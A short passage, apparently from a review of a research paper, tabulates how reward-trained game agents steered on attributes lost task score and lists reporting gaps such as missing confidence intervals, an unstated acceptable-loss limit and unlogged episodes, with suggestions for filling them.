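| Task score before and after | 29.67 and 15.6 (random play: 11.98) |
| Uncertainty | "±" is the spread across agents steered on different attributes. **Gap:** confidence intervals for harm and points |
| Largest acceptable loss | **Gap:** no limit stated |
| Side effects and other costs | Effects on other attributes reported. **Gap:** added time per decision |
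| Released material | Code. **Gap:** log of every episode |

A sentence each could fill several of these gaps, and the existing results are enough to calculate intervals over games. Measuring the variation between training runs would take more work, since four more reward-trained agents for each of the ten games would mean 40 new runs of several hours each. A limit on the acceptable loss is the only item that can't be added afterwards, because it has to be set before the results are known.
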